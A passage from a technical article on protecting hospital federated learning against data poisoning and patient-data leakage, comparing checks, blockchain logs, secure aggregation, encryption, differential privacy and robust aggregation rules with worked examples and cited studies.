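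**Summary statistics**, such as the average brightness of images or the share with pneumonia, can reveal that a hospital has exported its X-rays with black and white inverted. They are much less useful against careful poisoning. If the insider changed all 80 labels from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", the hospital's pneumonia rate would fall by one percentage point, probably less than the normal difference between hospitals. An intruder who controls the hospital's machine can also report false statistics. The statistics can expose a patient, for example if only one person is as old as the reported maximum age. FLARE can reduce that risk by adding noise to minimum and maximum values.

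A fingerprint of the whole dataset shows whether the data has changed since the hospital approved it. Provided that a separate machine computes the fingerprint, it would reveal labels flipped between two rounds, but not labels that were already false when the hospital approved the data. Ellrott and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the data and code with every trained model.

**Trial scoring** tests a model trained at one hospital on images at the others. NVIDIA includes this in FLARE as cross-site validation. With ten hospitals, each model is scored at nine others, and if one hospital's labels were shifted by one row during training, its model should score badly at all nine. AEPD describes a related test that adds one hospital's model to the shared model and measures whether predictions improve.

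A hospital can get a low score without doing anything wrong. Babendererde and colleagues measured how well local models marked tissue on a scale from 0 to 1. With no attack under way, the scores on bowel cancer images were 0.822 in Cologne, 0.748 in Essen and 0.691 in Leipzig. Leipzig had trained on slides from a different hospital, which may explain the gap, though each site had only one or two test cases. A strict minimum score could exclude the hospital whose patients the shared model most needs to learn about.

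A high score doesn't prove that the model is safe either. A backdoored model does well on ordinary images, and an attacker can submit a clean model for the trial and poison a later update. Trial scoring also gives the other hospitals a local model that may reveal something about the patients whose data trained it.

| Check | Honest errors it catches | Deliberate poisoning it could catch |
|---|---|---|
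| Schema and range checks | Missing fields, impossible values, wrong formats | Only careless forgeries |
| Label audit | Shifted labels, different diagnostic rules | Flipped labels, if there are many or the audit targets later changes |
| Summary statistics | Inverted images, an unexpected mix of diagnoses | Relabelling on a large scale |
| Dataset fingerprint | Accidental changes after approval | Changes made after approval |
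| Trial scoring | Errors that make the model much worse | Crude attacks on accuracy, rarely a backdoor |

Ellrott and colleagues suggest starting with public or synthetic data at two sites and adding faults, such as missing values, at one. The hospitals could use the same exercise to find which faults their checks miss.

### What a blockchain can prove

Some researchers propose recording updates on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code computed from data, like the fingerprints above, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. If every hospital keeps a copy of the ledger, nobody can secretly rewrite an old entry, because the altered entry would not match the other copies.

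If the hospitals sign their entries, the ledger can prove that a hospital's key signed a particular update and that nobody has altered the record since. If each hospital also records the hash of the shared model it received, the hospitals will notice when a malicious server sends one of them a different model.

The ledger can't show that an update came from untampered data. If an intruder relabels 400 pneumonia X-rays as healthy, the hospital's unaltered program will train on them and produce a poisoned update. The hospital will still sign that update with a valid signature, and every copy of the ledger will record the same correct hash.

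Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, combine a ledger with separate defences against poisoning. Their system filters out suspicious updates and limits the influence of the rest, then records hashes and trust scores on the ledger. They tested it on breast cancer data, and credit the filtering and robust aggregation with reducing the damage from poisoning and the ledger with making updates traceable. If the filter gives a poisoned update a high trust score, the ledger will preserve the wrong score. They also cite research that found most blockchain-based systems concentrate on authentication and logging rather than strong resistance to poisoning.

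In some designs, participants vote on an update before the ledger accepts it. This can reduce dependence on a single server, but the vote is no more reliable than the test participants use to judge the update.

*Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence* (Bhardwaj and Sumangali, 2026), a review of 26 studies, warns about delays and computing load. Blockchains that use proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles before adding an entry, are slow, and small medical devices may be too weak to run a blockchain at all. Ten hospitals that know one another don't need proof of work. A signed log with a copy at each hospital would provide nearly the same evidence. The log should contain hashes rather than updates, because an update may reveal patient data and a permanent log makes deletion difficult.

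### A hacked hospital with a valid certificate

Admission control makes it hard for an outsider to register a fake eleventh hospital, but it doesn't stop an intruder inside one of the ten real ones. The intruder's update comes from an approved address, over an encrypted connection, with a valid certificate and signature. FLARE's certificates last up to 360 days, so an intruder who went unnoticed for eleven months, as happened at TriZetto, could use the same certificate for nearly the whole time. Renewing it wouldn't help, because the hospital's administrator would request the new certificate without knowing about the intruder.

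Storing the private key in a separate security chip makes it harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the training machine may still be able to sign with it. Attestation could show that the machine is running the approved training program, but that program would still learn from false labels. The federation therefore needs a way to suspend a hospital immediately, without waiting for its certificate to expire. Suspension blocks further updates from the hospital but does not undo the effect of any poisoned updates it has already sent.

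## Keeping patient data from leaking through updates

Certificates and encrypted connections keep outsiders from reading a hospital's updates, but the server still receives them, and every participant receives the shared model built from them. NIST distinguishes input privacy, which prevents whoever combines the updates from learning about any individual update, from output privacy, which prevents people from using the finished model to learn about the training data. Secure aggregation and encryption provide only input privacy, so a federation that relies on them can still release a model that reveals information about patients.

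### How an update reveals training data

Suppose a model predicts readmission from a patient's age and blood pressure, with one weight for each and a constant called the bias. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. For a single patient, the gradient of each weight is the model's error $e$ times the patient's value $x_i$, and the gradient of the bias is $e$ alone:

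$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = e\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_i = \frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

If the gradients are 0.126 for age, 0.284 for blood pressure and 0.002 for the bias, the server can divide the first two by the third to get the patient's exact age, 63, and blood pressure, 142. If the training step includes two patients, the same division gives only a weighted mixture of their values.

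In a deep image network, an attacker usually has to search instead. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this fake image would produce, compares it with the hospital's gradient and adjusts the image to bring the two closer. This is called gradient inversion. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use a version that can be written as

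$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \big[1 - \cos(g(x), g^*)\big] + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $g^*$ is the hospital's gradient, $g(x)$ is the gradient for the guessed image $x$, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. The term $R(x)$ penalises grainy images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

An attacker who already has a patient's record can use membership inference to learn whether it was in the training data, without reconstructing any data. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that the record was included reveals a diagnosis. Updates may also reveal a disease label, a patient's demographic group or the institution that supplied the data, according to *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review.

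### Reconstruction under realistic training

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, attacked a simulated federation of four centres. Its network, with about 27 million parameters, turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Although the researchers made the attack easier by reducing the batch from eight image slices to one, 30,000 search steps recovered only coarse anatomical shapes. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was about 0.16, where 1 means the images are identical. They used one of the earliest inversion attacks, so the result is little evidence of how stronger ones would perform.

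Membership inference worked much better. Raggio and colleagues compared the gradient for a candidate scan with each centre's update and checked whether one update matched unusually well. The attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. AUC is the chance that a scan from the training set scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulated attacker had the original MRI and CT scans, which a server operator would rarely have.

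Valadi and colleagues tested stronger inversion attacks on ordinary photographs. The attacks mostly failed against five modern classifiers trained on 224-by-224-pixel images, even with one image per batch and an attacker who knew the correct label. Only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost entirely to noise.

In some other networks, much of the resistance seems to come from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales intermediate values by the mean and variance of the current batch. This makes the gradient depend on the private images in a more complicated way, so it is harder to invert. One version of the ResNet-18 network resisted attack in normal training but became vulnerable when the researchers fixed those means and variances. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) had already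 criticised an earlier medical attack for assuming fixed values, which are uncommon in practice.

Sharing batch normalization statistics helps the attacker. Participants usually send a running mean that combines 90% of the old value with 10% of the new batch's mean. If the server sent out 0.50 and a hospital returns 0.53 after one training step, the batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. On a vulnerable version of ResNet-18, recovering the exact statistics this way raised the reconstructed images' similarity to the originals (SSIM) from 0.030 to 0.054. Keeping the statistics at the hospital, as FedBN does, prevents this recovery, but Valadi and colleagues still reached 0.040 with statistics estimated from other images.

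Batch size alone is therefore a poor safety rule. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) considered batches below 32 unsafe, but a batch of two images was enough to protect Swin-T. The vulnerable ResNet-18 leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 small photographs. In the ten-hospital example, a general hospital's update combines 250 training steps on 32 images each, which should make inversion much harder than in these single-step tests.

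Hospitals can't assume they are safe, though. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical setups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model of similar images. A federation should attack its own model at its own batch size before deciding how much protection it needs.

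Changing the training method can also make inversion harder. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports 91.19% accuracy on chest X-rays without protection and 89.79% with a moderate defence. A stronger setting reduced one attack's SSIM from 0.2857 to 0.0579 and lowered accuracy by another 0.53 percentage points. These results apply only to the attacks the researchers tried and don't guarantee protection against new ones.

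Overestimating the risk can also do harm. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers predicted readmission after heart failure. The privacy authority concluded that the local models might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, and tests on photographs are weak evidence for or against leakage from such data.

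### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can alter the model. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model (13.4 million parameters) on discharge summaries and radiology reports. The server in the simulation added a layer that separates the inputs in a batch.

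Each unit in the layer responds only to inputs above its threshold. Suppose three words produce the values 2, 5 and 9. A unit with threshold 1 responds to all three, and a unit with threshold 3 responds only to 5 and 9. Subtracting the second unit's gradient from the first's leaves only the contribution of the word with value 2, and the division from the readmission example then recovers that word. The researchers used 1,000 such units.

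The attack recovered 27% to 75% of the text sequences exactly. Each sequence had 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a report typically contains 5 to 40 sequences. On discharge summaries, the rate was 65% to 70% with 64 sequences per batch and 27% to 29% with 256. Larger batches lowered the rate because more words fell between the same two thresholds. A server could compensate by adding more units, but that would make the extra layer easier to notice.

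The layer added about 193,000 parameters, or 1.4% of the model. FLARE lets a hospital accept only a reviewed model structure, which would block the layer. Parampottupadam and colleagues switched off every defence and used records without direct identifiers, so their figures are an upper estimate for unprotected text and do not predict the results for a well-run federation.

### Secure aggregation

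With secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share −2, and B and C share 3.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
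|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 − 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | −5 + 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | +2 − 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server sees 7, 5 and 0, and the masks cancel in the sum. Real protocols use very large whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original. The hospitals can agree on the masks through the server without revealing them to it, as long as they use their certificates to check whose keys they receive.

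If only hospitals A and B take part, they have no protection from each other. The sum is 11, so A can subtract its own 4 to get B's 7. The sum can't be hidden from them because each can calculate it from the change in the shared model. With three hospitals, A and B can combine their numbers to work out C's. Similarly, an intruder with access to nine of ten hospitals could work out the tenth's update, as could a malicious server that filled the other nine places with fake participants.

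If C drops out after the masks are set, the server receives 7 + 5 = 12, although A and B's updates add up to 11. The extra 1 is left over from the masks they share with C. The result matches the original total only because C would have sent 0. With real masks, the leftover would be a large random number and the sum would be useless.

To prepare for this, each hospital splits its mask secrets into pieces and gives one to each of the others. If C disappears, enough of the remaining hospitals can send their pieces to the server, which reconstructs C's masks and removes the leftover. But if C was only slow and its masked update arrived later, the server could unmask it. Each hospital therefore adds another random number of its own to its update, and the others help the server remove either that number or the masks shared with the hospital, never both. Ten hospitals could instead discard the round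 and start again with new training batches. Reusing the same updates would reveal C's update, because the server could subtract the sum without C from the sum with C.

When Raggio and colleagues added secure aggregation, the AUC of their membership attack fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres, with hardly any change in image quality. They call these values near-random, but 0.23 is well below chance, and an attacker who knew to reverse every guess would get 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients, so the low value may be a coincidence. They also tested only whether a particular centre had used a scan, not whether any centre in the federation had, which the summed updates might still reveal.

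The server can no longer inspect individual updates for poisoning, which makes secure aggregation harder to combine with many defences.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the three hospitals encrypt 4, 7 and 1. The server adds the encrypted numbers and multiplies the result by one third, and the hospitals decrypt the answer, 4. For $K$ equally weighted hospitals, the server computes

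$$\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta_{\text{average}}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Enc}(\Delta_k)$$

Unlike in secure aggregation, the server doesn't see even the sum of the updates. The weak point is the decryption key, which all the hospitals usually share, so a server that gets it from one hospital can read every hospital's updates. Whoever prepares FLARE's startup kits could also copy the key, so that person shouldn't work for the company that runs the server. A malicious server could also return one hospital's encrypted update in place of the average, and the other hospitals could decrypt it.

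*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Swedish registry data. Four sites held records of 660,427 people and trained models to predict heart attacks and heart failure. A neural network with only 66 parameters reached an AUC of 0.686 with encryption and 0.680 without it, so encryption did not reduce its accuracy.

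Training the network took 17 hours 42 minutes with encryption and 10 hours 29 minutes without it. Encryption explains at most part of the difference. Encrypting and decrypting an update took about 0.02 seconds, or five seconds over all 250 rounds, and a run with differential privacy but no encryption took almost as long, at 17 hours 25 minutes. Encryption also made the updates much larger. An update of 66 parameters needs 264 bytes at four bytes each, but took up about 5.4 megabytes when encrypted. The relative increase should be much smaller for large models, because one encrypted block can hold thousands of parameters.

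The overhead also depends on how the data are divided. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) summarises a dissertation that used 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients, divided among simulated hospitals. The last column shows how long a one-hour calculation would take if running time grew in line with the reported overhead.

| How the data are divided | Accuracy | Overhead from encryption | One hour becomes |
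|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 97.8% | 30% | 1 h 18 min |
| Different patients, plus one participant with ECG features for everyone | 98.2% | 58% | 1 h 35 min |
| Same patients, different measurements | 99.9% | 456% | 5 h 34 min |
| Mixed, with one participant also acting as the server | 97.1% | 1,200% | 13 h |

The ten hospitals with their own X-rays match the first row. Participants with different information about the same patients also have to exchange encrypted intermediate results, which probably explains much of the extra overhead. The accuracies don't isolate the effect of encryption, because training on pooled data reached 98.5%, less than the 99.9% in the third row, and encryption can't improve a model. Yüksel assumed an honest-but-curious server and did not test on a live hospital network, where slow connections could add delays.

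### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn from a result, including from the finished model. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one includes a certain patient. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

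Epsilon limits how much more likely one patient's data can make any result, and delta is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. Delta should be well below one divided by the number of patients. Leaving delta aside, if an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a patient was or wasn't in the data, seeing the result can make the attacker at most 73% sure when epsilon is 1, but up to 99.995% sure when it is 10. Real attackers usually learn less than this bound allows, but an epsilon of 10 is a weak formal guarantee.

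The usual method is to clip each contribution to a maximum length and then add random noise. With a maximum of 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). The noise masks the effect of any one contribution. Every round uses up some of the privacy budget, so a federation must report epsilon, the measure of privacy loss, for the whole training run.

#### Protecting a patient or a hospital

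To protect patients, each hospital clips every patient's gradient during local training and adds noise before it sends the update. If it clips per image instead, a patient with five X-rays gets a guarantee up to five times weaker. To protect a hospital, the federation clips the hospital's entire update, which makes it hard to tell from the result whether the hospital took part.

Hospital-level protection is much harder with few participants. If the clipping bound is 1 and the federation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum, the average has noise of 0.1 in each parameter with ten hospitals and 0.0001 with 10,000 devices. The average update has a length of at most 1. In the small digit-recognition network, which has 1,663,370 parameters, the total noise would have a length of about 0.13 with 10,000 devices but about 129 with ten hospitals, which is far longer than the update.

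If the server adds the noise, it sees the original updates first, so the noise protects patients only from other people. If ten hospitals instead each add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their own updates, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.1 if the server adds that noise once to the sum. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the combined noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. Colluding hospitals could subtract their own noise, so the others need to add slightly more.

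#### What the noise costs

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*. They conclude that models, especially those for images, can remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10 but often lose a lot of accuracy at about 1. These examples come from their review, and all results are percentages.

| Data and measure | Without noise | Looser limit | Stricter limit |
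|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 90 | 87 (ε = 7.9) | 84 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUC | 99.7 | 99.3 (ε = 8) | 92 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1 | 90 (ε = 10) | 81.6 (ε = 1) |
| Speech recordings, accuracy | 99 | 95 (ε = 7.5) | 88 (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69 | 61 (ε = 10) | about 43 (ε = 3) |
| Tissue slides in a federation, accuracy | 82 | 78 (ε = 10) | 81 (ε = 2.9) |

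At least four of the six examples used pooled data, so they don't show the full loss of performance in a federation. The tissue-slide model did better under the stricter privacy limit. More noise alone wouldn't explain that, so differences of a few points may reflect chance or tuning.

Small patient groups can lose more accuracy than the average suggests. If a batch contains 20 infants and 2,000 adults, clipping limits the infants' combined influence to a hundredth of the adults', but both are subject to the same noise. Only five of the studies in the review examined the effect on patients grouped by traits such as age or sex, and several of those reported wider gaps between groups. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, another 2026 review, cites accuracy losses of 5% to 10% on complex or imbalanced data and warns that accuracy can fall faster for rare classes. It also describes a federated breast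 cancer model that, with balanced data and careful tuning, lost no accuracy at an epsilon of about 1.9.

Sharma and colleagues' results show that a modest fall in AUC can accompany a large drop in detected cases. Adding noise to a simpler model with 11 parameters reduced its AUC from 0.663 to 0.623, but among 1,000 people who went on to have a heart attack or heart failure, the noisy model would have flagged only 18 instead of 204. Lowering the alarm threshold might recover some of them but would cause more false alarms. The researchers set epsilon to 10,000 for this model, which guarantees practically no privacy. For the neural network they set it to 1 but gave no total for the 250 rounds. Simply adding up the rounds would give 250.

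Large hospitals can offer their patients a stronger privacy guarantee for the same loss of accuracy, because each patient contributes a smaller part of the update. *HIV-PrivFed*, a 2026 study of HIV risk in several cities, found that epsilon fell steeply as the number of people per participant grew, but it lists an epsilon of 10 or less as a goal for future work.

### Trusted execution environments

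A trusted execution environment on the server can combine updates while hiding each one from the cloud company, its administrators and an intruder with full control of the ordinary operating system. Before sending its update, a hospital checks the attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software the environment is running. It then encrypts the update so that only this software can decrypt it. The environment decrypts the updates, averages them and releases only the new model.

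The calculation runs on unencrypted numbers inside the processor, so it is usually much faster than it would be under homomorphic encryption. The software inside can also examine individual updates. However, the hospitals have to trust the chip maker. They also need someone to review the software, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. The environment will run an approved program even if that program writes updates to a log.

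Researchers have broken this protection several times. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 read protected memory on Intel processors by exploiting a flaw in how they execute instructions ahead of time. TEE.fail, published in 2025, used a cheap device attached to the memory of current Intel and AMD servers to extract secret keys, including keys that let an attacker forge attestation. Software updates can fix some flaws like Foreshadow's. An attack like TEE.fail requires physical access, so the hospitals should ask who can open the server. Even without such a flaw, the timing and pattern of memory access can reveal something about the data.

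### Which attacker each method stops

The comparison assumes at least three hospitals and software that works correctly. "Noise added by hospitals" means patient-level differential privacy with a small epsilon for the whole training run.

| Method | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server that alters the model | Server working with one hospital | Participant or customer studying the shared model |
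|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, fixed model structure | No | Blocks added layers, but not altered parameters | No | No |
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates, shows the sum | Partly; the sum can still leak, and fake participants can expose an update | Protects the rest if at least two other hospitals are honest | No |
| Homomorphic encryption with a shared key | Yes | Yes, while it has no key or helper | No | No |
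| Noise added by hospitals | Limits what it learns about one patient | Same limit, if hospitals control the clipping and noise | Same limit | Same limit |
| Noise added by the server | No | No | No | Yes, within the limit set by epsilon |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | Yes, if the approved program also fixes the model sent out | Hides the other hospitals' updates | No |

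## Limiting the influence of poisoned updates

The privacy methods hide updates but don't stop a hacked hospital from sending a harmful one. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no fixed weighted sum of the updates, whatever the weights, tolerates even one "Byzantine" participant, meaning one that may send anything.

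### Clipping, medians and trimmed means

Norm clipping, which differential privacy also uses, shortens every update that is longer than a maximum $C$ before the server averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants in the round, not the number of images. In the earlier example, nine hospitals send +1 for one parameter and the attacker sends −10. With a maximum length of 2, the attacker's value becomes −2 and the mean is (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7 instead of −0.1. To choose the maximum, the server has to know roughly how long an honest update is. A maximum of 20 would leave the −10 unchanged, while a maximum of 0.1 would shrink the honest updates to a tenth of their size and slow down training.

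The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. With ten values, it is the mean of the fifth and sixth sorted values, which are both +1, so the result is +1. Sending −10 million would not change this result. As long as fewer than half of the hospitals are malicious, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values for a parameter, removes the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest, and averages the rest:

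$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}$$

With $k = 1$, the rule removes the −10 and one of the +1s, and the mean of the other eight is 1. The rule works only if $k$ is at least the number of attackers. If two of the ten hospitals sent −10, trimming one value at each end would leave seven +1s and one −10, and their mean would be −0.375.

Both rules allow small shifts within the range of honest clients' values, and these add up across parameters. Changing every parameter in McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network by 0.001 shifts the model a Euclidean distance of about 1.29.

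### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. It assumes that at most $f$ participants are malicious and gives each update a score:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With ten hospitals and $f = 1$, each score is computed from the seven closest updates. Every honest hospital's update is identical to at least seven others, so it scores 0, while the attacker's scores 7 × 11² = 847.

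Krum requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $f$ is the number of bad ones it must tolerate. Ten hospitals can therefore tolerate at most three bad participants, and tolerating one requires at least five participants. The server must also compare every pair of updates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten hospitals but about 50 million for 10,000 devices.

Using one hospital's update and discarding the other nine wastes most of the training. Multi-Krum therefore averages the $q$ updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a guarantee for a slightly adapted version whenever fewer than half of the participants are malicious. The guarantee limits the distance between the result and the mean of the honest updates to a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. With one attacker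 among ten hospitals, that multiple is 2.06 if the server uses one update and 0.23 if it averages nine.

### Trust scores and clusters

FLTrust, from 2020, does not rely on an honest majority. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own, which gives a reference update $\Delta_0$, and weights each participant's update by how well its direction matches:

$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i} T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

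Multiplying each update by $\|\Delta_0\|/\|\Delta_i\|$ rescales it to the length of the reference. If the reference is +1, the attacker's −10 points the opposite way and gets a trust score of 0, so the result is 1. With two parameters and a reference of (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) gets a score of 0.6 and an update of (0, 3) gets 0.

The main difficulty is the server's need for a clean dataset. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, object that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning. The objection is fair for phones, but hospitals could often assemble a few thousand X-rays that are public or used with patients' consent. If all of these showed adults, however, an honest update trained on infants' X-rays could be given no weight.

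In FLAME, published in 2022, the server groups updates that point in similar directions and drops the outliers, clips the remaining updates to the median length, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. FLAME needs no clean data, but it assumes that the honest updates form the main group. The noise does not by itself guarantee patients' privacy.

### An honest hospital that looks like an attacker

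In the next example, an honest children's hospital takes the attacker's place and sends +3 because its X-rays of infants require a larger change. The results below weight all ten hospitals equally and omit FLAME's noise.

| Rule | Nine +1, attacker sends −10 | Nine +1, children's hospital sends +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
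| Krum, f = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLTrust, reference +1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLAME | 1 | 1 |

The rules that completely remove the attack's effect also remove the children's hospital's extra contribution. Clipping keeps half of that contribution but lets the attacker lower the mean to 0.7.

The median can move a parameter in the opposite direction from a needed correction, which is worse than omitting the correction. In the first example of federated averaging, the parameter rose because the children's hospital's update of +0.100 outweighed the nine general hospitals' updates of −0.010 each. The median would lower the parameter by 0.010, even if the server weighted the median by image count. If this happened to parameters that matter for infants, the shared model could get worse for them in every round, even without an attack.

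No formula can remove this conflict. Suppose the server knows that exactly one of the ten hospitals is malicious, and it receives nine +1s and one +3. The honest mean is 1 if the malicious hospital sent the +3, but (8 + 3)/9 = 1.22 if it sent a +1 to blend in. Any rule based on these ten numbers must give the same answer in both cases. An answer of 1 could be wrong by 0.22, and the best compromise, 1.11, is wrong by 0.11 either way.

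The argument also works for $f$ malicious participants. Let $V$ be the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean, a measure of how heterogeneous they are. Any rule that returns the right answer when all honest updates agree must, in the worst case, have an error of at least

$$\|\hat{\Delta} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-2f}\,V$$

For ten hospitals, the factor is 1/8 with one attacker, 3/4 with three and 2 with four. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an upper limit of the same kind for a slightly adapted version of Krum, with a factor of $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$, which is 6.75 for one attacker and 10.5 for three. This limit is much higher than the theoretical minimum, though Krum's actual error may be below the limit. The error is zero if the honest updates are identical, because $V$ is then zero, but otherwise more rounds of training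 don't eliminate it.

The federation can reduce $V$, for instance by standardising how hospitals prepare their images, or give the server information that the updates don't contain. For example, a clean test set with enough infants could show whether the +3 helps them. Adding a second children's hospital also helps a little. With eight +1s and two +3s, the trimmed mean rises to 1.25, but the median stays at 1.

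### Two tests on brain scans

Raggio and colleagues tested the median in their federation that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Four centres with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients trained the model for 20 rounds, and a fifth, with 23 patients, served only for testing. The researchers poisoned one centre at a time by replacing 10%, 50% or 100% of the signal in its images with random noise. They measured the average error in Hounsfield units, the CT density scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. These are the errors at the outside centre:

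| Poisoned centre | Plain averaging, 10 / 50 / 100% noise | Median, 10 / 50 / 100% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 109 |
| A (15 patients) | 111 / 122 / 192 | 111 / 116 / 115 |
| B (14 patients) | 104 / 117 / 223 | 108 / 115 / 111 |
| C (21 patients) | 119 / 180 / 624 | 109 / 119 / 124 |
| D (29 patients) | 121 / 207 / 787 | 109 / 114 / 131 |

When centre D's images were pure noise, plain averaging produced useless images, while the median kept the error within about 22 units of its unpoisoned level. The median did better in all 32 comparisons at 50% and 100% noise across the outside centre and the three unpoisoned training centres. Some damage remained under the median, with the error at centre C rising from 98 units without poisoning to 127 with pure noise at centre D. Raggio and colleagues consider such a difference potentially relevant for radiotherapy, where doctors use the synthetic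 scan to calculate the dose.

At 10% noise the median won only 11 of 16 comparisons. Raggio and colleagues suggest that so little noise is hard to distinguish from normal differences between scanners. The size of the centres probably matters too, because all five losses occurred when one of the two smallest centres was poisoned. Unlike the median, their averaging gives larger centres more weight. Part of the median's advantage may come from giving centre D less influence, which an equally weighted average with clipping might also have achieved. Random noise is a crude attack, and the researchers did not test a backdoor.

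They could not try Krum, since it needs at least five participants.

A more elaborate approach combines several signs of trouble into one trust weight. Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, calculate six for each update:

- its length
- its similarity to a server reference
- its similarity to the other updates
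- the agreement of its signs with theirs
- how unusual it looks to a neural network trained on earlier updates
- its Shapley value, which estimates how much the update improves the model on validation data

The experiments simulated ten hospitals classifying the severity of dementia. The most realistic test used 436 MRI sessions from 376 people in the OASIS collection, and four of the ten hospitals were malicious. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

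| Attack | Trust weights | Plain averaging | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update multiplied by 30 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 66.9 |
| Update reversed | 67.6 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 67.4 |
| Noise added to update | 66.7 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Wrong labels | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 65.8 |

None of the differences from the trust weights is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 87 test scans. Plain averaging did as well as the defences even though 40% of the hospitals were malicious, so these attacks probably did little harm in this setup. The test therefore can't show which defence works. Krum's one poor result is hardly a fair test of it, because four of the ten hospitals were malicious and Krum's limit is three.

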